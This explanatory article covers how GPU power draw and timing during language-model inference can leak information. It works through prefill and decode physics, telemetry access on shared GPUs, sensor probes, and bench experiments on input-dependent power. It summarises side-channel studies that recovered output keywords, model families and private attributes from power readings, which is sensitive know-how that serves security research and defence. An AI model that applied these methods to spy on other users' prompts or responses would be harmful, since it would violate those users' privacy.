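# What GPU power draw reveals about language model outputs: the physics and the measurements

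## How a GPU produces a response, and who can observe it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, and a data-centre GPU can draw several hundred watts while running one. The power draw jumps when a request arrives, settles while the model writes, and falls when the response ends, so someone who can read the electricity use can learn something about the work without seeing the text. Learning about the response itself is harder, and how much they can learn depends on what else they can read and what they already know.

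### From prompt to last token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues) gives an example in which a user asks "Which is better, pizza or burger?" and the model answers "Pizza is better." That answer is four tokens long, counting the full stop.

The GPU begins with prefill, the phase in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. A model is a stack of layers, and its attention layers process each token using information from the tokens before it. These layers compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When they process a later token, they compare it with the earlier keys to determine how much weight each value gets. The GPU stores the keys and values in memory as the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them. Prefill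 ends with the first output token, "Pizza".

Decode produces the remaining tokens, one per step. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a step ends in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The layers condense the context into 2,048 numbers. A large matrix multiplication turns those numbers into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, which joins the context before the next step starts. Ordinary decoding must run the steps in order because each one needs the token from the step before, so a longer response takes more steps and more time. The KV cache grows throughout, and the attention layers reread it at every step.

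Prefill mostly strains the GPU's arithmetic units and decode mostly strains its memory, so the GPU draws different amounts of power in the two phases. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives typical figures of 80–90% of the GPU's rated power for prefill and 40–60% for decode.

That description holds for one request running alone on one GPU. In a busy service, the serving software uses continuous batching, which processes many requests together and lets requests join and leave the batch at each step. The GPU may be processing a new request's long prompt while it generates the fortieth token of another request's answer. The power reading then reflects the combined work and isn't labeled by request.

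In a mixture-of-experts model, the text influences which calculations the GPU performs, as well as how many. Certain layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The routing depends on the model's internal representation of the token, which in turn depends on the text so far. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models tested in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), has 128 experts and sends each token through 8, so a token uses 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters.

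### Power, energy and averages

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time, measured in joules. A device that draws one watt for one second uses one joule.

Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts during 0.2 seconds of prefill and then 200 watts during 4 seconds of decode. It uses 300 × 0.2 + 200 × 4 = 860 joules of energy. Instantaneous power, the draw at a given moment, was either 300 or 200 watts. Average power over the 4.2 seconds was about 205 watts, though the GPU never ran at that level. If the response were twice as long and decode took 8 seconds, energy would nearly double to 1,660 joules, but average power would fall only to 202 watts. An observer with only the averages would hardly notice the difference in length.

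Those numbers are invented, but the measured pattern is similar. Wang, Xiao and colleagues read the power of an NVIDIA A100 every 100 milliseconds, subtracted what the GPU drew when idle, and added up the remainder. A response of 256 tokens took about 440 joules, and each further token added about 1.72 joules. Two studies may seem to disagree because one includes idle power, which the GPU would have drawn anyway.

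Some power readings also come out of the hardware interface already averaged, so requesting a reading ten times a second does not guarantee ten independent measurements.

### What makes it a side channel

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the system was not meant to disclose. The classic targets are encryption keys. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PLATYPUS, an attack that recovered keys from a processor's own power readings using an account with no special privileges. Linux restricted access to those readings afterwards.

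When a GPU runs a language model, private text could affect its power draw in two broad ways. The text can change the numbers being processed, which flips different transistors even when the sequence of instructions is identical, or it can change which instructions run, as it does with routing. An attacker can't read the text directly from either effect and must first learn how power measurements correspond to text. Normally, the attacker collects measurements for which the right answer is known, fits a statistical model to them, and then applies that model to a victim's measurements. The accuracy reported from such an experiment depends on the set of candidate answers, since picking the right word out of 50 is much easier than picking it out of 128,256.

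### The operator: telemetry and request logs

The company or laboratory that runs the GPU is the best-placed observer. It has both telemetry (the readings that hardware reports about itself) and the request log (the serving software's record of each request).

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) polled each GPU every 100 milliseconds during the inference runs in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recording power, a running energy total, clock speeds, temperatures, utilisation and memory use. They then aligned these readings with a timeline of requests. They built the dataset because public serving datasets tend to leave out power, while public cluster datasets include power but lack controlled, labelled language-model runs.

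Wilkins and colleagues plotted the power of an NVIDIA H100 serving Llama-3.1-8B alongside the number of requests in progress. Requests arrived every four seconds on average. Power rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed on a plateau during decode, and dropped when requests completed. Each major change in power coincided with a change in the request count. Without that count, an observer would see the same changes in power but have to guess what caused them.

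What does a request log contain? Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released one from a commercial platform that covers 6.12 billion requests over a year. Its main fields are:

- identifiers for the request, the user (anonymised) and the serving instance that handled it
- the model and the type of API call
- the start time, the completion time and the time to first token
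- the number of input tokens, of output tokens, and of input tokens whose results were already in a cache from earlier requests

The number of cached tokens matters because a server that already holds the results for most of a long prompt has little prefill left to do. Anyone trying to explain the power trace from prompt length alone would then overestimate the prefill work.

That list does not include the prompt or the response. *FineServe* (2026), a dataset from a global commercial marketplace for models, likewise keeps timestamps, model identifiers and token counts, as metadata chosen to preserve privacy. An operator can also save the text, which an experimenter would need to test whether power is related to wording. An experiment that matches power to an ordinary request log can only relate power to timing, length and load.

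Matching a power log to the serving engine's events at sub-second precision is also fiddly. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source serving program, the engine records when each request enters the queue, is first scheduled, returns to the queue to make room for others, and produces new tokens. All requests in one processing step share a single timestamp for their new tokens. The documentation also states that the clocks used for these intervals are not comparable between processes. A power logger is normally a separate process, so matching its readings to the engine's events requires recording both against a common clock.

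Most of the request timings in vLLM's *Production Metrics* are histograms, which count how many requests fell into each range of latency or length. Histograms are adequate for monitoring a service, but to explain a particular bump in a power trace, the operator needs a record of each request. vLLM can produce one through its tracing feature, whose standard attributes include the request's identifier, token counts, time in the queue, and prefill and decode times. These attributes don't include the text either.

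### Outside observers: a shared machine or a sensor

An outside observer can read a hardware signal but has no access to the prompts, the responses or the request log. Such an observer could be another user of the same machine. Cloud providers sometimes split one GPU among several customers, for example with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which gives each partition its own compute and memory but does not divide the power sensor as cleanly. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energon* that power and temperature readings come from physical sensors and that an ordinary user can query them without administrator rights. They took seven readings a second for two minutes at a time. When they reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as MIG. Another user can therefore observe the GPU this way only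 where the operator has left the readings open.

Fu and colleagues assumed the same kind of access. Their observer was an unprivileged process that read a single power figure for the entire GPU while the victim's model ran inside a partition of an A100. In the version of the experiment closest to a real service, the process also held handles that let it add public requests to the victim's session but not read anything back, so "telemetry only" slightly understates its access. The method needed many such requests, plus reference sessions for calibration.

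The other way to observe a GPU is to attach a sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the auxiliary supply of an NVIDIA H200 and sampled it about 200,000 times a second. The probe measures current but not voltage, so it does not strictly measure power. The observer is usually the party under suspicion, but here the observer is an inspector checking whether a GPU operator is doing what it declared under an agreement on AI, and the operator is the suspect. The operator controls all the software but cannot touch the probe.

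Alhalawani and colleagues measured from closer still, holding a magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, directly beneath its processor. They recorded roughly 11 million samples during a single operation lasting 22.5 milliseconds, or about 500 million a second. Six such operations would fit between two consecutive readings in the Energon experiments. Results from a probe at that distance don't show what a cloud customer could learn from a telemetry query, and the probe could still be a threat even if telemetry revealed nothing.

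### Four things an observer might want to know

Headlines about "reading AI from its power use" run together at least four different achievements.

An observer may want to learn the output's length in tokens, the phase the GPU is in at a given moment, or the output's content, meaning the actual words. Outputs of the same length can differ in content, as "Yes" and "No" do. Length sometimes hints at content, for example when a service approves in one word and refuses in a paragraph, but that inference depends on the service and needs its own test. Alhalawani and colleagues inferred content directly, identifying with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 medical and privacy-related keywords a model had produced. They ran the model, which had about a billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi's CPU rather than a data-centre GPU.

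An observer may also try to learn about the prompt, or about context that the service has stored from earlier. Fu and colleagues studied models that keep part of a conversation's history in a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token updates. Their observer inferred an author's age from whole-device power while the GPU was processing public text. The power readings therefore leaked information about the stored history, but this result doesn't establish whether they would also reveal the words of a response.

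Chaudhuri and colleagues identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average and inferred design details such as the number of layers. They did not try to recover what users had typed. Kimpson tried to detect something broader, whether a GPU is training a model, serving one or sitting idle. His detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. His scheme puts all text generation in one category, regardless of the text.

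Success at one of these is not evidence of success at another, and their requirements sometimes conflict. A model's fingerprint has to work across prompts, so it should use features of the signal that stay stable when the text varies, whereas recovering content requires features that change with the text while the model stays the same. A method could therefore identify the model every time without recovering any of the text. The content attacks also start from a model the attacker already knows. Fu and colleagues assume this knowledge, and Alhalawani and colleagues train on a reference device of the same kind as the victim's.

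## Why power and duration follow the work: theory

A GPU uses most of its electricity to switch transistors and move data, and a model without experts does nearly the same amount of both for every token it writes. Simple arithmetic shows that the power signal therefore depends strongly on the amount of work, which grows with the output's length, and only slightly on the wording.

### Switching power and leakage

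A chip stores each bit as a voltage on a tiny piece of wire and the transistors attached to it. Together they behave as a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. Changing the bit from 0 to 1 charges the capacitor to the supply voltage V, which draws C × V² of energy from the supply, where C is the capacitance. Half of that energy turns into heat immediately, and the other half turns into heat when the bit returns to 0. Keeping a bit at the same value uses almost no energy.

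Adding this up over the whole chip gives the standard equation for power:

P = α × C × V² × f + P₀

- α, the activity factor, is the share of the chip's capacitance that charges up in an average clock cycle. It depends on the work, and it is the only term that the text can change directly.
- C is the total capacitance, which the chip's design fixes.
- V is the supply voltage. Because the equation squares it, 10% more voltage means 21% more switching power.
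- f is the clock frequency, in cycles per second.
- P₀ is static power, which the GPU draws whether or not it is working.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, divide static power into leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they aren't switching, and the constant draw of other components on the board. *Energy Calculus* (2026) also includes the power used to refresh memory and distribute the clock signal. Static power is substantial. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured idle power at about 20% of the rated maximum on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which is 140 watts for a 700-watt H100.

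Voltage usually rises with frequency because, as *The Joule Point* (2026) explains, transistors need a higher voltage to switch in time for a faster clock. If voltage rose in exact proportion to frequency, switching power would grow with the cube of the clock speed, so a 20% faster clock would increase it by 73%. Real GPUs don't follow the cube exactly, but a curve of this general kind fitted the measurements in *The Joule Point* much better than a straight line did. Speed alone doesn't determine power, however. On one GPU, two workloads with the same throughput differed by a factor of 2.7 in power draw.

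The activity factor accounts for differences like that. Lee and colleagues ran two matrix multiplications that took about the same time but drew 54 and 150 watts. The durations matched because the GPU's busiest processor had the same load in both, but the 54-watt multiplication left far more of the other processors idle. In another pair, one multiplication drew 197 watts and the other 236. The first read more of its data from the on-chip cache, which takes less energy than fetching it from the main memory.

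Their model sets α to the fraction of time each part of the GPU is active. This is convenient, but it treats a multiplier working on zeros the same as one working on random digits. The model's power estimates were off by about 8% on average for NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. That error could easily mask any effect of the values being processed.

### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory traffic limits decode

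A GPU stores the model's parameters in memory chips next to the processor and has to move them to the processor to use them. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A GPU decoding a single request therefore does about one operation for every byte it reads.

By the specifications that Wang, Singh and colleagues list, an H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 295 operations per byte, the ratio at which arithmetic and memory reads take equally long. Decode performs about 1/300 as many operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of each step because they have no data to work on. Engineers call such work memory-bound, meaning that faster memory would speed it up but a faster processor wouldn't.

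In prefill, the GPU can read a parameter once and apply it to every token of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens brings the ratio to about 1,000 operations per byte, well past the break-even point, and the work becomes compute-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. With a prompt of only 50 tokens, prefill is memory-bound, like decode, and takes about as long as one decode step. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) shows this effect in measurements of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model running on four GPUs, where prefill time barely rose until the prompt reached about 400 tokens.

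The break-even point varies with the hardware. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 206 operations per byte for the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Batching raises the workload's ratio of operations to bytes. When 32 requests decode together, one read of the parameters serves all of them, and the ratio rises to about 32, which is still below the break-even point, so decoding remains memory-bound.

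A "percentage busy" figure can miss the difference between prefill and decode. Wang, Xiao and colleagues profiled Llama-3-8B on an A100 and found that the processors executed instructions in only 27% of cycles during prefill and 24% during decode, but stalled for different reasons. Busy arithmetic pipelines accounted for about 37% of the stalls in prefill's main matrix multiplications but only 3–4% in decode, where waiting for memory was the main cause.

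### Why their power levels differ

During prefill, the arithmetic units, which take up much of the chip's power budget, are busy. During decode, they are mostly idle while the memory and its connections are busy. GPUs such as the H100 allocate only 30–40% of their rated power to the memory interface (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026, *RPU*), so a memory-bound workload leaves much of the budget unused.

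Moving data still takes a lot of energy. Adiletta and colleagues give 3.44 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for reading HBM3e, the memory in the H200, so fetching one 16-bit parameter takes about 55 picojoules. An arithmetic operation uses about 1 picojoule in total when the GPU's arithmetic units are running efficiently. At 3.35 terabytes per second, the memory chips would draw about 92 watts, not counting the energy needed to move the data around the processor. Decode power therefore stays well above idle even though the GPU does little arithmetic. *HAWK* (2026) likewise found that GPU power did not closely track computational efficiency across the two phases.

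The power drawn in prefill and decode depends on the model, hardware and software, so anyone inferring the phase from a wattage has to know the set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B on the A100 and H100, Golden and colleagues measured 75–100% of rated power in prefill and 50–60% in decode. Adiletta and colleagues measured 90% in prefill and 34% in decode for a 70-billion-parameter model split across four H100s. Ma and colleagues measured 150–282 watts in decode on a 700-watt H200 handling one request at a time, or 21–40% of rated power. Their models had only about 4 billion parameters, and their software left the GPU idle between operations.

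On some hardware the gap between prefill and decode power disappears. Golden and colleagues found decode at about 80% of rated power on AMD's MI300 and level with prefill on the wafer-sized Cerebras CS-3. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that average power stayed constant across inputs on a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, because memory transactions used so much of the power budget. Decode is slow because it is memory-bound, but whether it also looks lower in a power trace depends on how the manufacturer divided the power between memory and arithmetic.

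The height of the prefill peak has limited value for estimating prompt length too. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* reports that prefill power on A100s is below the rated maximum for the shortest prompts but quickly reaches it as prompts get longer. Longer prompts can then only widen the peak. The same applies to any workload that reaches the GPU's power limit, where extra work takes more time instead of more watts.

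### An 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU

The size of each effect is easier to see with numbers. Consider a single request running alone on an H100, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 500, under these assumptions:

- The model is dense, meaning that every token uses all its parameters. It has 8 billion of them at 16 bits each, or 16 GB.
- Memory delivers its full 3.35 terabytes per second. No real run quite manages this, so the decode times below are minimums.
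- The GPU draws 400 watts during decode, 57% of its rating, in line with the measurements by Golden and colleagues.
- Prefill sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak, and draws 600 watts.
- The KV cache costs nothing to read. This one is false, and the next calculation corrects it.

One decode step has to read all 16 GB, which takes 16 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or 4.8 milliseconds. Five hundred steps take about 2.4 seconds and, at 400 watts, use about 955 joules. (Prefill supplies the first token, so strictly there are 499 steps.)

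Prefill needs two operations per parameter per token, so processing 1,000 tokens with 8 billion parameters takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, this takes 40 milliseconds and uses 24 joules. Reading the parameters takes only 4.8 of those milliseconds, so arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

Decode thus lasts 60 times as long as prefill and uses 40 times the energy, even though it draws a third less power. The prefill peak stands out most in the power trace but contributes about 2% of the total energy. It is short enough to fall entirely between two readings taken 100 milliseconds apart.

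The weakest assumptions are the memory speed and the decode power. Adiletta and colleagues found that their four H100s used only 32% of peak memory bandwidth during decode, partly because starting each small operation takes time. At that rate, the 500 tokens would take 7.5 seconds. *The 1/W Law* (2026) models an H100 at about 300 watts with one request and 600 watts with 128. At the original memory speed, 300 watts would lower the decode energy to 716 joules. The totals are therefore rough, but the proportions are more reliable because every step reads the same parameters, whatever the speed.

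Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that a GPU draws static power for the full duration of a task, however little of the chip the task uses. If the idle draw of 140 watts approximates static power, it accounts for 334 of the 955 joules of decode energy, so more than a third of that energy would depend on duration alone.

### How context length enters

The amount of data the GPU rereads from the KV cache at each decode step depends on the model's design. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each a list of 128 numbers. That makes 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or 4,096 bytes at 16 bits per number, and 128 KB per token across all 32 layers.

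The minimum time for a step is therefore (16 GB + 128 KB × context length) ÷ 3.35 TB/s:

| Tokens of context | KV cache read per step | Minimum time per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.78 ms | – |
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 4.82 ms | 0.8% |
| 8,000 | 1.05 GB | 5.09 ms | 7% |
| 32,000 | 4.19 GB | 6.03 ms | 26% |
| 122,000 | 16.0 GB | 9.55 ms | 100% |

In the worked example, the context grows from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens during the response. Reading the cache adds about 24 milliseconds to the 2.4 seconds, or about 1%, so leaving it out made little difference.

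The prompt's effect on decode time is larger for long documents. A 500-token answer to a 32,000-token prompt needs about 3.0 seconds of decode, the same as a 625-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, so someone estimating answer length from decode time alone could be off by a quarter. The long prompt would normally be apparent from prefill, which would take nearly 2 seconds. Prefill work grows faster than prompt length because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For this model, those comparisons add under 2% to the arithmetic at 1,000 tokens but about 50% at 32,000.

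Caching can remove that clue, because a server that has already cached the long document skips most of the prefill but still rereads the whole KV cache at every step. Ma and colleagues found that measurements with repeated prompts understated prefill energy by more than a factor of ten until they turned caching off. An observer without the request log could mistake a cached long prompt with a short answer for a short prompt with a longer answer.

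Batching magnifies the effect of context. The requests in a batch share one read of the parameters, but each has its own KV cache. With 128 requests at 1,000 tokens of context each, the caches add up to 16.8 GB, more than the model itself. Models that replace most attention layers with a fixed-size recurrent state avoid most of this growth, so their time per step is a weaker indicator of how much text came before.

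### What output length changes

Doubling the response in the worked example to 1,000 tokens gives about 4.8 seconds of decode and 1,910 joules, with power still at 400 watts. Total energy therefore rises almost linearly with output length, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues found in their measurements.

Some kinds of task are easy to tell apart this way. Chung and colleagues found that models solving hard science problems with step-by-step reasoning produced 6,988 tokens on average, compared with 717 in ordinary conversation. On the example GPU, those responses would take about 35 and 3.5 seconds, a difference an observer could detect without a precise sensor. The measured energy per response differed even more, by a factor of 25, partly because the long sequences filled the memory and forced the server to use smaller batches.

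An observer who knows the model, the GPU and the context length can also estimate the number of tokens by dividing the decode energy by 1.91 joules per token, or the decode time by 4.8 milliseconds per token. A 5% error in the measured energy would put the estimate for a 500-token response off by 25 tokens. To count exactly, the observer would have to find the start and end of decode to within a few milliseconds, but a 100-millisecond polling interval covers about 21 tokens.

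### Where content can enter

Suppose a dense model is about to write either "pizza" or "burger", each a single token. By the time the software picks one, the GPU has already read all 16 GB of the model's weights and computed a score for every token in the vocabulary. The choice determines which table entry the GPU looks up at the start of the next step, but every entry is the same size, about 8 KB in Llama-3.1-8B. The GPU then reads the same 16 GB again and performs the same operations in the same order, whichever word was chosen.

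Content can therefore affect power only through the length of the text, work whose amount depends on the data, or the values the GPU multiplies.

Length is the largest of these effects. A response ends when the model generates a special end token, so the content determines when the power plateau ends. Wording also changes the token count, because a common name may be one token and a rare name four. But length does not distinguish two responses with the same number of tokens, however different their meanings.

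Expert routing is the main example of data-dependent work, but it reveals a limited amount about any one output. The 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B are all the same size, so for one request on one GPU, any choice of eight means reading the same number of bytes from different addresses. The number of bytes can change when the GPU processes several tokens together. If 16 requests decode in one batch and all their tokens need the same eight experts, the GPU reads eight experts per layer. If the choices are random, it reads about 82. Real traffic falls between these two cases, and the total depends on all 16 texts.

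Routing can also leave some processors, or some GPUs, with more work than others. The busiest part then determines the duration while average activity determines the power, as in the matrix multiplications that Lee and colleagues timed. In their simulator of GPU power, Wilkins and colleagues could draw each fluctuation around the current power level independently of the previous one for dense models, but they had to account for correlation between successive fluctuations for mixture-of-experts models. They attribute this correlation to data-dependent routing. This suggests that routing affects power, but it falls far short of showing that the text can be recovered from power measurements.

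A model with early exit would be a stronger case, because it stops after fewer layers when an intermediate prediction is confident enough. If it stopped after 16 of 32 layers, that step would read about half the parameters and take about 2.4 milliseconds instead of 4.8, so easy tokens would take less time than hard ones. Ordinary Llama models run every layer for every token, so they don't have this difference.

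The values themselves change the activity factor, because when a multiplier receives a new number, only the wires whose bits differ from the previous number switch. During decode, this could affect only a small share of the total energy. The parameters make up nearly all the memory traffic, and their bits are the same whatever the text. The KV cache does depend on the text, but at 1,000 tokens of context it makes up less than 1% of that traffic. The 16 billion arithmetic operations in a step would use about 0.016 joules at 1 picojoule each, also less than 1% of the step's 1.91 joules.

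In prefill, by contrast, arithmetic on numbers derived from the prompt makes up 16 of the 24 joules by the same rough accounting. In theory, the values in a prompt should therefore affect power more than the values behind each output token. If the GPU is already at its power limit, higher activity can't raise the wattage, so the driver lowers the clock speed and prefill takes slightly longer.

These estimates leave out the energy needed to move operands inside the processor, so the true share in decode could be several times larger. Even a 1% effect could leak information, since an observer who can repeat the same request many times can average out the noise. An attack is harder, though, because the numbers inside the model depend on the whole context as well as the latest token. "Pizza" at the start of a recipe and "pizza" at the end of a complaint produce different values, so an attacker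 can't learn one power signature for the word and look for it everywhere.

### Speculative decoding: fewer steps for predictable text

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one decode step, whereas everything so far has assumed one step per token. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. Decode is slow because the GPU has to read all the parameters at each step, so checking several tokens in the same step adds little time. Processing five tokens instead of one raises the ratio only from about one operation per byte to about five, far below 295.

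The number of passes then depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, provided it accepted the ones before. The average number of tokens per pass is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4. At 50%, the average is about 1.9. A 500-token response therefore takes about 149 passes at 80% and 258 at 50%.

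If the draft model has 500 million parameters, proposing four tokens adds 1.2 milliseconds to each pass. The predictable response then takes about 0.9 seconds and the less predictable one about 1.5, compared with 2.4 without speculation. An observer who had learned the generation speed from ordinary prose and then timed a response of repetitive code would estimate its length at about 290 tokens instead of 500.

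Speculative decoding therefore makes duration a worse measure of length, but it also makes duration depend on how predictable the text is. Anyone who also knows the token count, for example from the request log, can divide it by the duration and learn how predictable the response was on average. The power trace would not easily show which passages were predictable, because a pass that yields five tokens uses about as much energy as a pass that yields one. The passages differ in the timing of their tokens, with predictable text arriving in larger bursts.

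A busy server may not use the technique at all. Adiletta and colleagues note that it is effective only at low batch sizes. With 64 requests and five tokens to check for each, the GPU processes 320 tokens each time it reads the parameters. This exceeds the break-even point of 295, so the arithmetic units have no spare capacity and every rejected guess adds time.

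## The same operation on different numbers: bench experiments

Several researchers have repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU, changing only the numbers in the matrices, to measure how much those numbers affect power draw. Some of the differences were large, but the largest came from inputs that no language model would produce.

### Random values and repeated values

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100 with a 400-watt limit. They ran the multiplication 100 times in a row. In one test, every element of the first matrix was 2.0 and every element of the second was 0.5. In the other, each element was a separate random number between 0 and 1.

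The GPU drew about 398 watts with the random values, 67% more than the 239 watts it drew with the repeated ones. It also ran about 4% slower on the random values, at 18.6 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) instead of 19.4. Each multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion operations, so each used roughly 108 joules with the repeated values and 188 with the random ones. Power varied by less than 2% across the three machines tested, so differences between machines can't explain the gap. On an AMD server CPU, random values raised power by only 19%, from 158 to 188 watts, and speed didn't change.

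The likely cause is bit flips. A wire switches when its bit differs from one number to the next. If every pair of numbers is 2.0 and 0.5, the input wires never switch, which lowers the activity factor in the power equation.

If this is right, the order of the numbers should matter as well as their size. Bhalachandra and colleagues filled half of each matrix with zeros and the other half with random numbers. When they spread the zeros evenly among the random numbers, the GPU drew as much power as it did with fully random matrices. Even a checkerboard of zeros and one repeated nonzero value brought power close to the limit.

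The most direct evidence that bit flips affect power comes from a CPU. In *Energy Efficiency Features of the Intel Skylake-SP Processor*, Schöne, Ilsche and colleagues (2019) repeated a single instruction, exclusive-or, on all the cores of a two-processor server. This instruction flips a bit in one number wherever the other number has a 1, so they could choose exactly how many bits flipped each time. The server's power ranged from 362 to 420 watts depending on the data alone, while the clock and instruction rate stayed constant. At 3 GHz, each additional flipping bit added about 3.1 milliwatts per core, while a bit that stayed at 1 added only 0.8 milliwatts. Nobody can count flips this precisely inside a GPU's matrix units, so on GPUs the explanation has to be inferred from patterns in the inputs.

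### Which patterns change power

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested many more patterns in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. They multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100 with a 300-watt limit, using 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, 8-bit integers, and 16-bit numbers on the GPU's tensor cores, the specialised matrix units that AI software normally uses. For each pattern, they averaged power over ten sets of random numbers, with at least 10,000 multiplications per set. Power changed by up to 38%.

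They varied four properties of the inputs:

- **Distribution.** Drawing every element from a small set of values lowered power. So did raising the average of floating-point numbers while keeping their spread the same. Changing the spread around an average of zero made no significant difference.
- **Bit similarity.** They started with one value throughout each matrix and then randomised some of the bits in each element. Power rose as they randomised more bits.
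- **Placement.** Sorting the same numbers lowered power, and it fell further when small numbers in one matrix met small numbers in the other.
- **Sparsity.** Replacing elements with zeros lowered power in an unsorted matrix. In a sorted floating-point matrix, zeros at first raised power, which peaked when they made up 30–40% of the elements.

Bit flips would account for much of this. Sorted neighbours share many of their leading bits, and scattering zeros among them breaks up the sequence. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Numbers clustered around 1,000 have the same sign and nearly the same exponent. Doubling every number in a matrix only raises each exponent by one, which would explain why the spread mattered so little. Gregersen and colleagues call the bit-flip explanation a hypothesis. Power tended to fall as the bits of the paired numbers became more alike,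 but not consistently. The trends were similar on an H100 and an older V100, and weaker on a Quadro RTX 6000.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compared how much the values and the number format affect the energy an A100 uses per operation. It tested every combination of five formats, six kinds of value and two memory layouts. Going from all zeros to values chosen to flip as many bits as possible raised the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. Changing the format from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point raised it by a factor of 13.5. The clock speed was the same for all six kinds of value, so it can't explain the factor of 1.88. The researchers wanted to know how much secret computation an operator could hide from a power meter, so they included extremes that ordinary software wouldn't reach.

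### How a power limit turns watts into time

If the inputs would push a GPU above its power limit, its firmware throttles it, lowering the clock frequency, and usually the voltage too, until power is back at the limit. The GPU then takes longer to do the same work.

Suppose a GPU with a 400-watt limit uses 100 watts of static power and 300 watts for switching. New inputs cause 10% more switching per clock cycle, which would bring the total to 430 watts. If the voltage stays the same, the clock has to fall by 9% to get back to 400 watts, and the multiplication takes 10% longer. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock, a drop of about 3% is enough, because switching power is then proportional to the cube of the clock speed. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that voltage falls much less than the clock when large multiplications reach the limit, so real GPUs should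 be closer to the first case.

Their rule of thumb is that the time a throttled multiplication takes is roughly its energy divided by the power limit. They compared two programs for the same multiplication on NVIDIA's B200. One needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the other but used 5.6% less energy and finished about 5% sooner.

The result from Bhalachandra and colleagues fits this account. Their random matrices brought the A100 to within 2 watts of its power limit, and it ran about 4% slower. But Gregersen and colleagues found that, for a given number format, average runtime stayed constant to within microseconds even as power changed by up to 38%. They had chosen the largest power-of-two matrix size that didn't consistently throttle the GPU, so it rarely slowed down.

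Horace He tested the role of the power limit by changing it. In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (He, 2024), an A100 limited to 330 watts reached 295 TFLOP/s on matrices of zeros and 257 on random matrices. His benchmark code, posted under the username Chillee, shuffles the order of the inputs and takes the median of ten runs, so gradual warming of the chip is an unlikely explanation. As he lowered the power limit, the advantage of zeros generally grew, though it shrank again at 100 watts, the lowest setting. When he held the clock low enough that neither input reached the limit, both ran at the same speed, which indicates that the difference in time came from throttling.

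Whether a GPU is throttling determines which reading shows a difference between the values it processes. Ujeniya's *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* compared random, steadily increasing and constant values. On an A40 running at its 300-watt limit, power was the same for all three, but the clock and speed differed. On an A100, the clock stayed at 1,410 MHz and only power differed. On an H100 capped at 500 watts, speed differed again. A throttled GPU can therefore draw the same power for different values while its clock or finishing time differs.

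### The Olmo timings

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same effect misled engineers building training software for the Olmo mixture-of-experts models at the Allen Institute for AI. They were comparing two ways of sending tokens to experts, and one seemed to make the experts' matrix multiplications faster. However, one test used random weights while the other used whatever was in memory. When both tests used the same weights, the advantage disappeared.

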